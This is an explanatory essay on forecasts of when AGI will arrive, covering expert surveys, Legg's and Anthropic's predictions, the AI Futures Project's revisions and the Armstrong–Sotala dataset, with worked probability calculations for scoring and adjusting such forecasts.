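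The panel's forecasts imply an even chance of AGI by about 2057, later than the median answer of 2050 suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It also asked when this would happen if it happened at all. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. For the overall chance to be 50%, this conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Drawing a straight line between the answers for 2050 and 2065 puts that in about 2057, though this is only approximate because it treats the medians as one person's answers. By comparison, the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI an even chance by 2047.

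OpenAI's date is a goal. Pachocki, its chief scientist, said of the company's target dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them", as quoted by Redwood Research. OpenAI may have set the date without expecting to meet it, so missing it would not necessarily mean that OpenAI had predicted wrongly.

### Why forecasters shouldn't expect to change their minds in a known direction

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that when a model such as GPT-4 comes out, many people try it, are impressed and become much more worried about AI. This makes sense if the model is better than they expected, but if they expected it to be that good, they should have been worried already.

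The general rule is that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is:

probability now = Σ (chance of each possible piece of evidence × probability after seeing it)

Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, but also sees a 50% chance that next year's models will persuade them to raise that estimate to 30%. Their estimate should already be at least 15%, because even if they would otherwise drop to zero, the average is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 0% = 15%.

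The rule doesn't require rises and falls to be equally common. Suppose someone's forecast is 20%, and they think there is an 80% chance of good news about AI progress. Good news would raise their forecast to 24%, and bad news would cut it to 4%. The average is 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 4% = 20%, so their forecast is coherent even though they will usually revise it upwards. If each later revision also has an 80% chance of being upwards, they will make three upward revisions in a row about half the time.

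One run of revisions in the same direction doesn't prove that a forecaster is biased. Finding a bias would require averaging revisions over many separate questions, and most people who forecast AGI have answered only a few.

Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but in 2023 he cut this to between five and 20 years, "without much confidence". Either he was surprised by what language models could do, or he had been slow to act on things he already knew. We can't tell which from a single revision. He gave no probability for his new range, and the first event that could count against it is the arrival of AI smarter than people before May 2028.

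The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2030. It doesn't apply to median dates, which tend to move later each year that AGI fails to arrive, even if nothing else happens.

### How much of Legg's probability is left?

Legg's forecast is the best one for seeing this, because it is old and he gave it a shape. At the end of 2011 he wrote that he had expected roughly human-level AGI at about the same date since 1999. He described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve that rises quickly and has a long tail of late dates. If we measure time from the start of 2012, a mean of 2028 and a peak in 2025 give

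chance by year t = Φ((ln t − 2.70) / 0.37)

where t is the number of years since then and Φ is the standard normal curve's running total. At the end of 2026, t is 15 and the chance is about 50%. In an interview in 2011 Legg gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Interpolating between those dates gives about 45% by now.

Legg put about half of his probability on dates that have now passed. If human-level AGI doesn't exist yet, he gave that outcome a chance of roughly 50%, so his forecast hasn't failed. But it isn't yet much evidence of skill either, since anyone who expected AGI in 2100 gave the same outcome a chance of nearly 100%.

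Someone who adopted Legg's curve in 2011 and has since learned only that AGI hasn't arrived would now have a median of about 2031. Legg's recent date for minimal AGI is 2028, and his range for full AGI starts in 2031. If "roughly human level" in his old forecast meant minimal AGI, he now expects it sooner than that curve alone would justify. If it meant full AGI, his view has hardly changed or has become slightly more cautious.

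Legg also made predictions about the years in between. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reports that Legg expected computers capable of 10¹⁸ calculations per second to be commonplace by 2020. No supercomputer in the standard ranking exceeded that speed until 2022, and such machines are still far from commonplace. In 2011 he also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all mostly learned. The best early candidate is Gato, a DeepMind model from 2022 that could chat, describe pictures, play games and control a robot arm. If Gato counts, the delay ratio is about 1.3, but Gato didn't process sound, so a strict reading gives a later date. Both intermediate predictions were late, but not by enough to make 2028 look unreasonable.

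### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic's prediction, for late 2026 or early 2027, is the next to come due. Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and "early 2027" could mean as late as June. When Ryan Greenblatt examined the prediction for Redwood Research in late 2025, he first struggled to work out how confident Anthropic was.

Anthropic's blog post said "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Its submission to the White House said that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which the blog post cited, said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. If Anthropic meant what the essay says, it gave only an earliest date, and the date passing wouldn't by itself make it wrong. Greenblatt assumed that the company meant a probability of about 50%.

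He also made the description testable. Powerful AI, as he understands it, could do all or nearly all AI research work, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction is false. Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance.

Greenblatt gave a 94% chance that it would not arrive by then, and Anthropic gave 50%. If it doesn't arrive, the result favours Greenblatt by a factor of 1.9. If it does, the result favours Anthropic by a factor of about eight. A miss should therefore reduce Anthropic's credibility somewhat, but much less than an arrival would reduce Greenblatt's.

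Anthropic should already be less confident than it was that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Greenblatt reasoned that anyone who gave this a 50% chance must have put perhaps 25% on it happening before October 2026. October passed without it, which leaves 25 of the remaining 75 percentage points, or a 33% chance, unless other evidence has raised the estimate.

Anthropic published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt wrote some to fit its AGI date. He did this by compressing the timetable of "AI 2027" to 60% of its length. Lifland and Kokotajlo have since found that progress has been slower than that scenario predicted.

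| Date | What Greenblatt thought Anthropic's date implied |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually succeeds at tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually succeeds at two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast, and AI usually succeeds at tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
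| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

AI agents are far behind this timetable in the length of tasks they can complete. OpenAI's agents still can't complete most two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, so they haven't reached even the March stage. OpenAI is a different company from Anthropic, but Anthropic has published nothing to suggest that Claude usually completes many months of work alone.

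The speed-up looks quite different, although Greenblatt expected the two measures to rise together. The fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's researchers reported in March 2026 was more than double the timetable's 1.8, though it was probably exaggerated. Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by about 70% in autumn 2026. Greenblatt's conversion would then put Anthropic ahead of the September stage. But the conversion is a rough guess, and AI may be helping to choose experiments as well as with engineering.

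His own forecasts for 2026 were too cautious in at least one respect. By extending METR's trend, he predicted an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured slightly more than that in May. He also said in advance how he would react to faster progress. If AI had met the June stage, he would have raised his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15%, with an even chance by the start of 2031. Few forecasters make such commitments, which make it harder to reinterpret the evidence later.

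### The AI Futures Project's three revisions

The AI Futures Project revised its dates three times in 2026, each time earlier. In April Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The team moved its dates by a small amount in August and a much larger amount in November.

This time the main milestone was a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the rest of the team, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November the whole team thought it would probably happen in 2027, assuming companies or governments don't deliberately slow development.

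Three revisions in the same direction do not necessarily show bias, because the team had moved the other way in 2025 and METR's estimate for Anthropic differed from what the team's model had predicted.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that many of the people who changed their minds after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their own acceleration. "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" he asks. Under the rule about predictable revisions, anyone who expected METR to confirm the company's account should have changed their minds before METR published. But people who doubted the account because Anthropic benefits from seeming fast could reasonably wait for an outside check.

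The November forecast uses several methods, whose results differ by more than a year. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extrapolating from the speed-up reported by staff gives mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its older model that match METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. Several of these methods depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures, so they could easily all be wrong together.

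Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli objects mainly to the second milestone, AI that beats experts at everything. The two milestones need separate scores because, by January 2028, the team could be right about AI research and wrong about AGI.

### Is AGI always 20 years away?

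An influential argument for ignoring all these forecasts predates every one except Legg's. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range. The dates often differed by 50 years or more. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nothing distinguished experts from non-experts.

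One study tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which gives the idea little support.

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how people reached their predictions, in which one option was "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave an argument or a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, appeared in both groups.

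Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look very different, although the numbers are small. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same data, omits duplicates and some entries collected in a biased way, leaving about 65 predictions. Only 13 of those made since 2000 came from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates of 2033 for the AGI researchers, 2051 for the other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside AI and futurism.

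In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion that experts predict AI dates badly, because experts still disagreed widely, many old predictions had failed, and people rarely become good at a task without feedback. The point about feedback has held up best, since people who forecast AGI may wait decades to find out whether they were right, compared with a year at most for next year's benchmark scores. The wide disagreement does show that most experts must be wrong, but they could still predict better than other people.

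The data suggest that predicted dates for AI tended to move later as time passed. AI Impacts found almost no relationship between when people made a prediction and how many years away they put AI (a correlation of 0.13). This doesn't necessarily violate the rule on revisions, because someone who consistently thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always have a median 20 years ahead. But they would have to believe that nothing they see in the meantime brings AGI closer, which is hard to believe about the past few years. The data also compare different people at different times. Legg is an exception to the pattern, because he kept his date as the gap shrank from nearly 30 years to about two.

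AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a prediction in public give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. Most entries in the table of AGI dates are public statements, while the panel's dates are survey answers. This difference may explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050.

### Adjusting a company leader's deadline

One way to use such a date is to stretch it by the delays in earlier predictions:

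adjusted date = date of the forecast + delay ratio × time predicted

Anthropic's forecast of March 2025 was "late 2026 or early 2027", which is 22 months later if read as the start of January 2027. Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders gives a delay ratio between 1 and 3. A ratio of 1 leaves the date unchanged, 2 moves it to November 2028 and 3 moves it to September 2030.

To get a probability, we also have to decide how likely each ratio is. Suppose that ranges that span the same multiple are equally likely, so that a ratio between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. The next table uses this assumption to show the probability for different values of the largest ratio allowed.

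| Delay ratios allowed | Median date | Latest date | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | May 2028 | September 2030 | 40% |
| 1 to 6 | September 2029 | March 2036 | 24% |
| 1 to 10 | January 2031 | July 2043 | 19% |

The chance for 2027 halves between the first row and the last, and the latest date moves by almost 13 years. Past company deadlines are little help in choosing a row, because Todd's range covers predictions made only about six months ahead. All three rows also assume that powerful AI will arrive by the latest date shown, so every figure in the last column would be lower for anyone who doubts this.

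The choice of largest ratio matters more for longer forecasts. Raising it from 3 to 6 makes the latest date a year and a half later for a six-month deadline, and five and a half years later for Anthropic's 22-month forecast.
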